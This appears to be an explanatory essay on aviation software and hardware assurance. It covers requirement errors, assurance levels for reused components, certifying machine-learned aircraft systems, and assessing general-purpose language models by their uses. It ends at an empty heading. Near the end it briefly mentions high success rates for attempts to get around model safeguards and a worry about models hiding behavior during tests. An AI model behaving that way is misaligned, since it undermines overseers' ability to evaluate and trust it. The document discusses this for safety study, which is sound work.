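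The airplane pitched up while climbing through 36,000 feet and reached 41,000 feet as its indicated airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The stall warning activated, but the crew returned safely to Perth. The software complied with DO-178B, but DeSalvo and Fogarty traced the error to a missing requirement about which stored values the unit should set when it powered up in flight.

In another scenario, specialists reviewed the requirement for how long a handover between the autopilot and the main flight controls could take, and judged it correct. A flight test with one engine out on an upward-sloping runway then showed that the time allowed was too long. In a third scenario, designers assumed that pilots would not move the controls while the autopilot was on, because the flight manual told them not to, but some pilots did.

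Only one of the eight scenarios was mainly a coding error. A supplier's program kept a count of flights since the last system test, but used the counter before giving it a starting value. The supplier's own testing missed the error because the test sequence included a step that set the counter. The program also shut the system down when the counter reached a certain value, but it should have alerted someone and kept running.

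DeSalvo and Fogarty conclude that flawed requirements usually cause the problems that do occur. They add that Boeing did not believe following the industry guidelines alone would have revealed the weaknesses in its highly integrated designs. In some cases, engineers had accepted the effects of a failure on each system separately, but the combined effect on the airplane was catastrophic.

The study shows how such errors escape better than it shows how common they are. Most of its scenarios involved requirements, but the FAA had asked for research on requirements and the researchers chose cases accordingly. Nearly all the evidence also came from one manufacturer. That manufacturer's admission that the guidelines were not enough is more persuasive, because it had little to gain from saying so.

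A later FAA-sponsored study, *Identify Safety Issues in Integration of Complex Digital Systems* (Wilkinson, Hall and colleagues, 2020), came to a similar view using a wider range of airplanes. It surveyed a dozen publicly reported accidents and incidents in which a fault or design error had spread between systems. In 2008, for example, a faulty unit on a Qantas Airbus A330 sent spikes of false angle-of-attack data to the flight controls, which abruptly pushed the nose down. Fifty-three people went to the hospital, 12 of them with serious injuries.

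In such cases, the components that receive bad data often respond as their requirements specify. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that verification under DO-178C and DO-254 does not address this, since each component already meets its requirements. They too chose cases that fit the problem they were studying, and one of them, Leveson, developed STPA.

If the pattern holds more widely, raising a program from level B to level A will do little to prevent many of the errors that matter most. More rigor at the system level could help more, because that work includes validating requirements. But specialists reviewed and approved the handover time, and it was still wrong.

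### The dispute over why the standard seems to work

In *Software Safety: Where's the Evidence?* (2001), John McDermid, a software safety specialist at the University of York, argued that standards of this type assume, without convincing evidence, that the development process they prescribe will produce sufficiently safe software. He wanted developers to present evidence about the program itself, showing that it could not contribute to particular hazards.

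Researchers who take a more favorable view of DO-178C concede part of this. Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *DesCert*, a report on tools for producing certification evidence, that the activities in many safety standards affect safety only indirectly. Rushby accepted that nobody knew exactly why the aviation approach worked. Cautious design, experienced staff and a strong safety culture may contribute as much as the written objectives. He therefore thought it risky to change the process or hand it to less experienced companies, since either could remove something important without anyone noticing.

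Rushby also suggested how careful checking could support a claim about very rare failures, even though it cannot measure a failure rate. Checking can raise confidence that a program contains no dangerous errors, and a program without them will not fail dangerously however long it runs. Experience in service can then add to that confidence.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a program has a 10 percent chance of containing a dangerous error, and that the error would cause a failure about once in a million hours. After 5 million hours without a failure, the chance that the error is there falls below 0.1 percent. If the error would cause a failure only once in 100 million hours, the chance falls only to 9.6 percent, even though that failure rate is still ten times the limit for catastrophic failures. Early service therefore reveals frequent errors well, but confidence that a program has no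 rare ones still depends mostly on the original checking. This example shows how the approach could work but not that it does, because nobody has measured how likely a level A program is to be free of dangerous errors.

Michael Holloway of NASA addressed a different part of McDermid's complaint. DO-178C lists objectives but doesn't explain how meeting them makes software safe enough. In *Explicate '78* (2015), Holloway reconstructed the argument that the standard leaves implicit, so critics can examine each step and check what supports it. The argument still needs evidence for its premises, including that the requirements given to the programmers are correct.

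Holloway's later work on Overarching Properties puts that premise first. As Shankar and colleagues describe the approach, a developer must show that the system's stated intent is accurate, that the design is correct with respect to that intent, and that anything extra in the system does not harm safety. The developer of the 777 software could have shown that the code matched its written requirements and still failed to show that the stated intent was accurate, because those requirements did not cover a restart in flight.

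## Whether a component can have a level before its aircraft is known

Engineers need to know how an item will be used to judge whether its requirements are right, and the level it needs also depends on that use. Yet suppliers design navigation receivers, displays and engines before they know every aircraft that will carry them, and a supplier can tell a customer that a receiver's software is at level C.

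These statements are compatible because they use "level" in two senses. The demanded level is the rigor that an item's role on a particular aircraft requires. The achieved level is the rigor its developers actually applied, and it stays the same whichever aircraft the item goes into. An installer also needs evidence of fit, which shows that the item's requirements suit its new role.

Only the demanded level is undefined before the aircraft is known. A supplier can finish the work behind the achieved level before it has a customer. It can also start on the evidence of fit by assuming a role for the component, though somebody must later compare that role with the real one.

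The regulations tie a component's requirements to the aircraft it is installed on. The FAA applies section 25.1309 to equipment "as installed on the airplane". EASA's special condition for electric and hybrid propulsion systems installed on certain aircraft applies only once the applicant has identified the intended aircraft. The level can also depend on the type of aircraft, even when the severity class is the same. A function that can contribute to a catastrophic failure condition starts at level A on a large airplane, but on a vertical-takeoff aircraft EASA may allow A, B or C, depending on the aircraft's category.

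### One receiver in two roles

A satellite-navigation receiver can have to meet different requirements on the same flight. The FAA circular *Airworthiness Approval of Positioning and Navigation Systems* (AC 20-138D, 2016) gives typical severity classes for navigation failures. Position information counts as misleading if it is wrong and nothing alerts the pilots.

| | En route, terminal area and simpler approaches (LNAV, LNAV/VNAV) | Approaches with finer satellite guidance (LP, LPV, GLS) |
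| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of navigation | Major | Major |
| Misleading information | Major | Hazardous |
| Level under the direct rule | C | B |

On the approaches in the right-hand column, the receiver uses corrections to the satellite signals to guide the aircraft more precisely. Pilots who follow a wrong position during such an approach have little height or time to notice the error. En route, the aircraft is usually far above the ground, and the pilots or a controller have longer to spot it.

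Suppose an airline has a receiver with level C software that it uses only en route, and now wants to fly LPV approaches with it. The new use tightens the limit on misleading positions from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, and the direct rule requires level B even though the receiver hasn't changed.

The required level depends on the rest of the aircraft as well as the type of approach. The FAA notes that losing satellite navigation may be major if the aircraft has no other navigation system, but minor if it has a suitable one. It also says that level C software in a flight management system may be acceptable for functions with hazardous effects, and suggests using the guidance on assigning levels when a design contains independent functions. This matches the rule that two independent members at level C can satisfy a hazardous set.

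The FAA normally reviews the receiver's software and hardware when it approves the equipment, but it still wants confirmation at installation that the level suits the intended function.

If the achieved level is too low, the installer or operator can sometimes narrow the component's role instead of redoing the development work. Some systems that calculate a descent path from air pressure gained approval before 20 November 1989, possibly to a standard too low for a major failure condition. The FAA advises operators of aircraft with these systems to observe the intermediate altitude limits on the approach, using the main altimeter to check that they do.

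The aircraft may also lack equipment that a component's approved function needs. For example, a receiver may be approved to guide an aircraft along a curved path of fixed radius, but if the aircraft lacks an autopilot or display that can support this, the installer must disable the function.

### Building first and checking later

A supplier that has to build a component before it knows the aircraft assumes a role for it, designs for that role, and tells customers what it assumed. The car industry calls such a component a "safety element out of context". *Assurance Benefits of ISO 26262 compliant Microcontrollers for safety-critical Avionics* (Schwierz and Forsberg, 2018) describes how chip makers use this approach. They assume the safety requirements that a future system might place on the chip, design the chip's protections to meet them, and typically publish a safety manual with the information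 customers need. A customer who ignores the maker's assumptions can no longer rely on those protections.

Aviation regulators do something similar under technical standard orders, which let them approve equipment against a minimum performance standard before anyone installs it. EASA warns that there may be a gap between the level behind such an approval and the level the installation needs. For equipment with a European approval, it expects the installer to verify four things:

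- The minimum performance standard is good enough for the aircraft.
- The aircraft can tolerate the equipment's known problems, deviations and limitations.
- The severity classes that the supplier anticipated match the aircraft's needs.
- The levels of the equipment's functions and items are high enough.

The installer does not have to repeat all the supplier's work. EASA specifies how much of it counts toward approval of the aircraft.

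| Supplier's work | Credit at installation |
| --- | --- |
| Verifying that the equipment meets its requirements | Full |
| Controlling versions and changes | Full |
| Recording assumptions | Full, but the installer must deal with those passed on |
| Validating the requirements for functions that the standard covers | Full, within the equipment itself |
| Validating the requirements for other functions | Partial, with no credit for whether they suit the surrounding system |
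| Judging how requirements that the supplier added affect the aircraft | None |

Designers can take less credit for a supplier's work when its results depend more on the aircraft. A supplier can show that a program matches its requirements without knowing the aircraft, but whether those requirements are right depends on the aircraft. If the aircraft's designers adopt the performance standard as their own requirements, they can reuse the supplier's validation against it. Otherwise, they have to validate the equipment against the requirements they write.

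EASA gives this credit only to equipment with a European approval, because the foreign standards do not currently address development assurance. Equipment approved elsewhere may be just as good, but the installer has to demonstrate this, perhaps with the supplier's help.

Commercial off-the-shelf chips make the same problem harder, because their makers often do not disclose the development records. Under the EASA guidance in force in 2018, as Schwierz and Forsberg reconstruct its reasoning, an avionics company had to support the claims that the chip behaves as its maker describes and that the chip as used meets the needs of the equipment around it. For a complex chip, the company defined and tested a "usage domain", meaning the features and settings it would rely on.

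Stated conditions need to be specific enough for an installer to check. The FAA's example is equipment that converts true headings to magnetic ones, which may be valid only between 82 degrees north and 82 degrees south. The supplier should also reassess its claims periodically and require data updates, because the Earth's magnetic field changes. An installation can therefore stop meeting its conditions even if nobody alters the aircraft.

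### Why level A for everything is not enough

A supplier could try to avoid the problem by developing every item to level A. EASA allows a version of this for hybrid and electric propulsion, where suppliers may follow its guidance for the fullest category of development assurance from the first application so that the system is easier to install on a wide range of aircraft later.

This ensures that the achieved level is never too low. It does not provide evidence that the item fits the aircraft, because an item can fully meet requirements that are wrong for that aircraft.

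The rules for radio beacons show how this could happen. Some beacons combine a transmitter that gives direction with one that gives distance. International standards treat the two as in the same place if, for beacons used in terminal-area approaches, their antennas are up to 260 feet (80 meters) apart, or up to 2,000 feet (600 meters) for beacons used in operations such as en route flight. When a published route uses such a beacon as a waypoint, the country's authorities define exactly where the waypoint is.

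Suppose a requirement specified the distance antenna's position instead. The program could meet every level A objective and still guide the aircraft to a point hundreds of meters from the right one. The FAA prohibits using the distance antenna's position as the default in such cases and warns that departing from the published definition can mislead the crew.

Requirements right for one aircraft can also be wrong for another. For example, satellite signals that bounce off an aircraft's structure reach the antenna late and distort the calculated position. Engineers developed and validated the standard model of this error with flight data from large fixed-wing aircraft, so the FAA asks anyone installing a receiver on a helicopter to consider whether the model still holds. Finding out may take further flight tests or analysis, and more rigorous work on the receiver's software would not answer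 the question.

Independent validation of system requirements at levels A and B offers some protection. But a supplier that develops a component before the aircraft is known can validate those requirements only against its own assumptions about it, and a second reviewer at the same company may share those assumptions.

### Requirements that go back up

The requirements described so far mostly flow down from the aircraft to its systems and then to items. Developers also add requirements as they make design choices. ARP4754B defines a derived requirement as one that introduces behavior or characteristics beyond those in the higher-level requirements.

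Suppose the receiver's programmers decide, without being asked, that the receiver should repeat the last good position for up to five seconds when the satellite signal drops out, so that the display does not flicker. An aircraft on approach at 140 knots travels about 360 meters in five seconds. The pilots get no warning, so the old position is misleading information. The programmers cannot tell how serious this is because they do not know what else on the aircraft uses the position.

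Patmos Engineering explains that software and hardware teams must therefore send derived requirements back to the system and safety processes to make sure the requirements do not harm safety. When an outside supplier cannot fully determine the effects of its equipment's derived requirements, EASA expects the installer to ensure that the aircraft's safety team receives them. The last row of the credit table covers this work.

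ARP4754A was ambiguous about which requirements had to be sent back to the safety team. Under its formal definition, a requirement that traced directly to a higher-level one was not derived. A team could therefore have linked the five-second delay to a general requirement for a steady display and concluded that the safety team did not need to see it. Another passage in ARP4754A supported a broader reading of "derived". EASA recommends the 2023 definition, under which the delay clearly counts as derived because it adds behavior.

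Installation can also create failure conditions that no supplier could have listed. A receiver may send its position to both the navigation display and the terrain warning system, which compares the position with a map of high ground. A single wrong position could lead the crew toward a hill and prevent the map-based warning. Someone who assessed each system assuming the other worked would underestimate the danger. Integrated modular avionics, in which many functions share computers, creates more opportunities for such combinations.

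To find them, engineers need tests on the assembled systems as well as analysis. ARP4754B puts more emphasis on looking for unintended behavior, and Jama Software lists some conditions to test, such as out-of-range values, noise on data connections and power interruptions. But according to SAE International's *AIR6218A Constructing a Development Assurance Plan for Integrated Systems* (2026), engineers still need guidelines for planning this work at the level of the whole aircraft and across system boundaries.

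When engineers find a new combination, they must return to the functional hazard assessment, add the failure condition and classify it. This may raise the level required of the receiver, even if its supplier finished the software years earlier. Jama Software warns that item-level changes may never reach the hazard assessment, so the recorded failure modes no longer match the aircraft. Something similar happened with MCAS, when Boeing raised the limit on stabilizer movement without updating the system safety assessment.

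### Modification and reuse

Most aircraft projects reuse at least some existing systems. Voros (2015) complained in *Planning for the Application of ARP4754A for New and Modified Aircraft Projects* that ARP4754A mainly described the development of all-new, complex aircraft, and that its passages on reuse and modification could be unclear and inconsistent. EASA has since also judged the modification examples in the 2010 edition incomplete, and it tells developers not to use them as a reference.

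ARP4754B has an expanded section on modification and reuse. According to Jama Software, it requires a documented change impact analysis, in which the developer assigns each element to one of four categories. The category determines what development assurance work the element needs. The examples below are based on the ordinary meaning of the category names. They concern an older airliner whose owner wants to add LPV approaches.

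| Category | Possible example |
| --- | --- |
| Unmodified and Unaffected | Cabin lighting |
| Affected | An existing display that will now show guidance for the new approaches |
| Modified | Receiver software with the new approaches enabled |
| New | An added antenna |

Older equipment may lack the records that developers would produce today. If a product did not originally go through a recognized development assurance process, EASA decides whether a change to it needs one mainly by how critical the affected systems are and how far the change extends. It typically requires one when a change to a system behind a level A or B function adds a function, moves functions between pieces of equipment or introduces new technology. A software change typically needs one too, unless its effects are limited and existing processes cover it. The applicant must show that the change is sound and does not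 damage anything that worked before. It must also make sure that weaker original data do not undermine the assurance for the change.

The "Affected" category covers parts that nobody has altered but whose role may have changed, so it matters most for the difference between demanded and achieved levels. The angle-of-attack sensors on the 737 MAX were such parts, because MCAS gave them a far more critical role. Classifying the sensors as "Affected" would have required engineers to trace the effects of MCAS back to them and reconsider what one false reading could do.

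## Machine-learned components in aircraft

Engineers can assign a level to a component without knowing how it works inside. If a neural network reads camera images to help steer an airplane, they can still list what happens when its output is missing or wrong, classify the effects and apply the assignment rules. According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), existing industry standards provide suitable methods for judging how critical an algorithm is and setting its level. Developers have more difficulty doing the work that the level requires, because most of it is designed for programs that people write from requirements, and a network gets its behavior from training.

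### Why tracing and coverage reveal little

A neural network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and repeats this through several layers. In supervised learning, developers supply examples with the correct answers, and a training program adjusts the weights until the network's answers are close to the correct ones. The FAA-sponsored report *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes a small network that uses about 2,300 adjustable numbers to turn a 128-pixel picture into a distance and an angle.

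Nobody can match an individual weight in a neural network to a requirement. Reviewers can still trace a requirement to the network's code, but that code is mostly a loop that multiplies and adds, and the same loop could run a network that finds runways or one that recognizes birds.

Structural coverage has a similar weakness. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every part of a network contributes to some degree to every answer, so a single test can reach 100 percent coverage. Even the strictest coverage rule would not reveal badly chosen weights, because the network executes the same instructions whether its weights are good or bad.

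Machine learning also makes it harder to say what counts as a development error. A network can give a wrong answer for an ordinary image even though nobody made an identifiable mistake in the data, the code or the training. Paul and colleagues note that nobody expects such a network to be right every time, so they treat a wrong answer as a possible failure condition even when the network performs as well as its developers expected.

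SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to write a standard for machine-learned components in aircraft. The committee began with a gap analysis, SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), which explains why developers could not reliably use the existing standards for AI.

### What developers must show instead

EASA calls its main substitute "learning assurance". In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024), EASA adapts the usual definition of development assurance to cover errors in a data-driven learning process. It also requires the component to reach a specified level of performance, handle data it was not trained on (generalization) and tolerate disturbances (robustness).

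EASA applies these demands to an "AI/ML constituent", a new layer between the system and the item. A constituent contains at least one item with a trained model, and the conventional items that prepare the model's inputs and process its outputs. Systems and items outside the constituent still follow the usual standards.

The developer has to define the conditions in which the constituent must work, which EASA calls the operational design domain. For a camera system, these might include lighting, weather and types of runway marking. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on EASA's latest draft, reports that EASA regards the declared domain as a "proxy" for traceability. Developers cannot show which requirement produced an output, but they can show that the aircraft was within the declared conditions at the time. This is weaker than tracing the output to a requirement, since the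 output may be wrong even within those conditions.

The data then do much of what detailed requirements do in conventional software. Bezzecchi and colleagues list the data qualities that EASA wants developers to define and check, including completeness, accuracy and correct labels. Developers must also record how they produced each version of the model, from the raw data to the final training run. Leaving a condition out of the data has much the same effect as leaving out a requirement. If no training image shows a flooded runway, nothing in the process specifies how the network should handle one.

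To check generalization, developers test the model on data kept out of training. EASA also wants a measurable bound on how much worse the model could do in service. The number of test images limits what testing alone can show. The runway study, for example, had 26,396 test images. If a network processed all of them without a serious error, and the images were a random sample of what it would meet in service, the testers could be 95 percent confident that it makes a serious error on fewer than about one image in 8,800. At one image per second, a network at that limit would make a serious error about once in two and a half hours of use.

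An error on one image need not send an airplane off the runway, because the system can compare that image with the ones before and after it. But images from the same landing resemble each other, so 26,396 of them provide far fewer independent tests. The calculation also fails if the aircraft encounters conditions missing from the sample. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists a research project, MLEAP, on practical methods for checking generalization, robustness and the completeness of data.

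A model that passes these tests may still behave differently on the aircraft, because developers train it on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a much smaller avionics computer. EASA expects them to document the conversion and demonstrate that it did not degrade the model. If they later change the avionics computer, they must work out which parts of the assurance to repeat.

The FAA puts more weight on measuring the finished model. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it has described six characteristics to industry and expects applicants to write requirements based on them:

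- how closely the model's outputs match the expected values in the data
- how the model behaves inside and outside its operating domain
- how large an error to expect when the model is in use
- how much confidence the statistics support
- how far the output moves when the input changes slightly
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

The FAA is concerned that the draft SAE and EUROCAE standard emphasizes the development process over the model that will fly. John McDermid made a similar complaint about software standards in 2001.

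### How high a level regulators will accept

Under Issue 02, EASA will initially accept supervised learning only in constituents that contain no items at level A or B. EASA explains that there is little operating experience with the new guidance, and that some of the hardest objectives have no anticipated means of compliance at those levels yet. It will accept unsupervised learning, in which the training data come without correct answers, only at level D. It left reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, for a later issue.

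EASA also says that developers should not lower the level of any item inside a constituent, but that it will revisit this limit after gaining experience. The effect of the limit depends on how one reads it. Suppose a network and a conventional program can each stop the aircraft, and losing both would be catastrophic. The ordinary rules would allow level C for the network if the program is independent and at level A. On a narrow reading, the limit only prevents developers from splitting a constituent's level among its items, so the network could still be assigned level C.

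Bezzecchi and colleagues seem to read it more broadly, writing that a learned element gets no reduction simply for being part of a larger system. On that reading, the network would need level A, which the cap forbids, however good the conventional backup. Machine learning could then contribute only to failure conditions classed as major or milder.

EASA has since moved toward binding rules. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which responds to the European Union's AI Act with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to write the general framework into the rules for each area of aviation. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI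 (systems that reason from an explicit store of knowledge) and operations with no human user present. EASA does not mention the cap or the ban in its announcement of Proposed Issue 03 or in its summary of the 2025 proposal, so Issue 02 remains its clearest public statement of both.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes a possible relaxation in the new draft. If a system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, an EASA board could reduce its required level of rigor by one, though never for the most catastrophic failure conditions and never below a fixed minimum. This would depart from the traditional rules, which give credit for independent protection but not for accidents that a system might prevent. The draft is not binding, and the essay covers only its opening chapters.

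The FAA has proceeded case by case. Its roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation, and proposes starting with lower-risk uses. The roadmap also cites the latest standards for aircraft collision avoidance, which already use risk models produced with machine learning.

An early test case was a Collins Aerospace function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins used a compact neural network in place of a conventional algorithm that needed a lot of computing. The function was at level D because it only advises the pilot, who makes the decision. Collins submitted its network design, operating domain, training data and test results. The FAA recorded the agreed method of compliance in an issue paper, a document for settling questions on a particular project.

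Level D was also a natural place to start because DO-178C requires neither low-level requirements nor code coverage below level C, so a network at that level is missing less of the usual evidence. But even at level D, the FAA wanted evidence about the data and the operating domain that a conventional program would not have needed. The agreement also made no allowance for the network being only one part of a larger system.

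After the roadmap, the FAA continued its technical meetings with industry and sponsored research. The joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, could eventually align the two regulators, as DO-178C did for software. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025, and slides from the same month, SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave the committee's target publication date as June 2026. But EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), issued that June, still listed the standard as under development. EUROCAE also plans a supporting document and a study of reinforcement learning, both targeted for June 2027.

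According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first edition will cover only levels C and D because the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on guidance for A and B. The Air Current adds that it will cover only supervised-learning models that are frozen after training. The standard would therefore give developers a common method below EASA's cap but no way to exceed it.

### A runway-alignment system at level A

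Paul and colleagues examined what a safety argument above that cap might look like. Their hypothetical system would keep an airplane on the runway centerline after touchdown, for example if the pilots were incapacitated. Cameras on the nose and both wings would each feed a separate subsystem consisting of a neural network and a filter that blocks unusual images. Each network would estimate the airplane's distance from the centerline and its heading relative to the runway. The flight management system would combine the three networks' estimates and send commands to the autopilot.

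The team carried out a functional hazard assessment based on ARP4761. For research purposes, the team assumed level A because a failure could be catastrophic whether or not a human could override the autopilot.

| Part of the design | Failure condition | Class | Minimum level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole alignment system | Loss of steering | Catastrophic | A |
| Whole alignment system | Incorrect steering | Catastrophic | A |
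| All camera subsystems together | Loss of steering data | Catastrophic | A |
| All camera subsystems together | Dangerously misleading steering data | Catastrophic | A |
| Network | Wrong output from a distorted image | Not classified separately | Not stated |
| Network | No output, because the filter blocks unfamiliar data | Not classified separately | Not stated |

The last two rows come from asking how a trained component could go wrong. An image may be tilted, stretched or noisy in a way that the training data did not include, or a new camera may change all the images slightly. The filter reduces the danger of a wrong answer by giving no answer. But losing the data from all three subsystems is also catastrophic, so a filter that blocks too much could be as dangerous as one that blocks too little.

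Having three subsystems protects against a broken camera but may not protect against a training error that all three networks share. Paul and colleagues require the flight management system to report a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row. If the developers trained the networks on similar data, the same unusual markings could cause the same error in all three. The estimates would then agree, so this check would not detect the error. For that error, the three networks would count as a single member of the functional failure set, as would three computers running the same faulty program.

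The requirements also differ from those for conventional software. At the top level, the subsystem must calculate the angle between the airplane and the runway. At the lowest level, a requirement applies to the training data instead of the code. The data must include every known variation in the input that could affect the output, apart from deliberate attacks. This requirement doesn't cover variations that nobody has thought of. The study also lists no numerical requirement for the angle's accuracy, although the FAA expects applicants to specify the model's precision and error.

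Earlier researchers trained the network on images from a flight simulator. They trained four versions, each on images with different lighting, and a fifth on all the images. The table gives each version's error, which combines the squared errors in distance and angle.

| Training images | Tested in the afternoon | Tested in the morning | Tested under overcast | Tested at night |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
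| Afternoon | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Morning | 4.7 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Overcast | 3.9 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 71.1 | 69.6 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

When trained on afternoon images, the network lost almost no accuracy in the morning or under overcast skies, but its error at night was about 20 times as high. Good results in several new conditions are therefore weak evidence about the next one, and excluding night from the declared operating domain would improve safety. Training on all the images helped a great deal, but the error at night was still four to six times as high as in the other conditions.

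All of these images show one simulated runway from a camera on the right wing of one type of small airplane. Testing on them does not establish how the network would perform on another runway, with a real camera, or with the nose and left-wing cameras, which would see the runway from different positions. These gaps do not undermine the study's main purpose, which is to develop a safety argument using the network, but they leave that argument far from one that a regulator could accept at level A.

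Paul and colleagues built that argument on Michael Holloway's Overarching Properties. To show that the network meets its requirements, they want the final checks to use data kept separate from the development data, so that developers cannot tune the network to pass them.

It is harder to show that nothing extra in the network has an unacceptable effect. In conventional software, reviewers can look for code that no requirement calls for, but nobody can pick out the unneeded parts of a network. The team instead asks developers to identify every way the network could contribute to a hazard and address each one through requirements on the network or on the equipment that receives its output. The argument then depends on the list being complete, which the team concedes is hard to prove for real-world systems. The team also leaves developers to decide how to show that each premise holds. The study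 therefore sets out what developers would have to demonstrate at level A, but does not demonstrate it for this network.

### Whether learned components need rules of their own

The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents US aerospace companies, argues in *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* that regulators should judge machine learning by its role in the system "rather than by regulating the model itself". It says a learned component should face no higher safety requirements than a conventional one with the same risk, and regulators should add rules only where they find gaps. The association expects current certification to be largely suitable for models that stay fixed after training.

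Others want specific requirements for learned components even where the risk is low. EASA requires its full trustworthiness analysis, which covers safety, security and ethics, for every application. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the pilots' association ECA goes further and considers "black box" systems unsuitable for the uses it discusses if nobody can understand or track their decisions. Taken literally, this could exclude many neural networks, whatever their level.

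The two sides also disagree about bias. The industry association considers it important but outside the remit of aviation safety regulators, while EASA includes fairness in its framework. The FAA leaves wider social questions out of its roadmap but counts bias as a safety matter when it affects how well a system works. Its example is a pilot-health monitor that works better for some ethnic groups than for others. A functional hazard assessment could cover this case, since failing to detect a sick pilot is a failure of the monitor's function.

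The association is justified in asking for equal safety requirements, but the evidence for meeting them can differ. A network and a conventional program in the same role could both have to reach level B, while the network's developers submit data records and generalization tests instead of traced code. EASA's cap is compatible with equal requirements as long as there is no accepted way to produce the network's evidence at level B, because a conventional program without adequate evidence would not be approved at that level either.

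The ban on reductions is harder to reconcile with equal treatment, at least on the broad reading, because a conventional item may have a lower level when its developers can show independence. The ban makes most sense for a pair of networks. Separate teams may train them with different tools but still use data with the same gaps, and no one can inspect the weights to rule out a shared mistake. That reason is much weaker if the network is paired with a conventional program that uses a different sensor, such as a receiver that follows a radio beam along the runway centerline. Engineers could then examine independence in the usual way, and a blanket ban would discourage a design that limits the damage from a network's errors.

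## Assessing a general-purpose model through its applications

The network in the runway study had one function, estimating the airplane's position, so analysts could ask what would happen if the estimate was wrong. A general-purpose model has no specific function when its developer releases it. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns from vast amounts of text, and customers then adapt it to their own tasks, often by writing instructions called prompts. Several safety engineers argue that nobody can say how rigorous the work on such a model must be until someone has chosen a use for it.

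### From no purpose to no level

The argument follows the order of an aviation assessment:

1. A model without a purpose has no definite list of functions.
2. Without functions, analysts cannot list the ways they might fail or the effects, so there are no failure conditions.
3. Without failure conditions there are no severity classes, and without classes there is no level.

John Rushby, who studied why the aviation software standard seems to work, and Robin Bloomfield of City, University of London, argue that if a system has a specific job, engineers can work out its hazards from that job and its surroundings (*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, 2024). For a language model by itself, engineers would have to consider every job anyone might give it, in every setting. Bloomfield and Rushby's short position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025),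 adds that a specific purpose lets engineers identify and quantify the possible harms, and derive from them the level of assurance the system needs.

The first step of the argument is the weakest, because a model does have a function of sorts, such as answering questions in text. Its developer can list wrong and missing answers as failures, just as the supplier of a navigation receiver can list wrong and missing positions before anyone installs it. But the effect of a wrong answer depends on who acts on it, so the developer cannot assign a severity class without knowing the application. The argument therefore holds even if the model has functions. It concerns only the level of rigor required, though, and a developer can do careful work before any customer appears.

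Bloomfield and Rushby think a general-purpose tool should be more highly assured because it will face more demands than any single application built on it. Aviation rules, however, base the required level on the worst failure condition on one aircraft, so a part fitted to 5,000 aircraft needs no higher level than the same part fitted to five. Still, a widely used model is more likely to end up in a role where a mistake is severe, and the same mistake can then occur in many places. These are good reasons to do more work on popular models, but they don't show how much more is needed.

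### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), of the University of York, reach a similar position from safety engineering practice in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. They use "downstream" for traditional assessment, which examines a product where people will use it. "Upstream" safety is the work that developers of general-purpose models do on the model itself, mostly testing what it can do and adding safeguards.

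Their example of downstream assessment is a humanoid robot, which needs different work to make it safe depending on where it is used. In a care home, it may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so the designers have to limit its force and take great care over the control software. In a factory, the same robot mainly endangers maintenance workers, and the most important protection may be a way to switch off its autonomy before they approach.

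Test results for a general-purpose model are hard to interpret without a specific application. McDermid and colleagues observe that in some tests, tens of percent of attempts to get around a model's safeguards succeed, while safety engineers may aim for no more than one unsafe failure in a million hours. They point out that whether this apparent gap matters depends on how the model is used.

A developer could assume some uses in advance, as makers of car components do. McDermid and colleagues found this difficult even for an electric motor. One of them advised on a motor that a carmaker might fit at every wheel, at the rear wheels only, or with one on the rear axle and one at each front wheel. Analyzing all the arrangements was more complex than analyzing one actual car. A language model has far more varied possible uses, many of which its developer has never thought of.

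*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), from the York group, describes how the two kinds of work might fit together. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The paper starts from the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific environment. At the top of its structure is an ethics argument about how to balance safety against other aims, such as privacy and fairness. Below it, each system that contains AI has a safety argument based on its own hazards. At the bottom are arguments about the models, with one template for models built for a specific purpose and another for general-purpose models.

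One of their examples shows how knowing a model's use helps in assessing it. Researchers had trained a model to recommend drug doses for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sudden changes in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, can harm these patients. The researchers knew of this hazard, so they checked for such changes and found that the model recommended them in 35 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent for the clinicians who had treated the same patients. They retrained the model with a penalty for large changes in dose, and the figure fell to 8 percent. An overall accuracy score would have given them no reason to check for these changes.

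Habli and colleagues think general-purpose models, which are released with no stated context, conflict with long-established safety practice. They make an exception for certain abilities, such as hiding behavior during tests, which worry them in any setting. They also acknowledge that there is no conclusive evidence that safety cases work, and that industries have adopted them mainly because they seem sensible. The argument for assessing models through their uses therefore depends more on its logic than on any record of better outcomes.

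### One model in three roles

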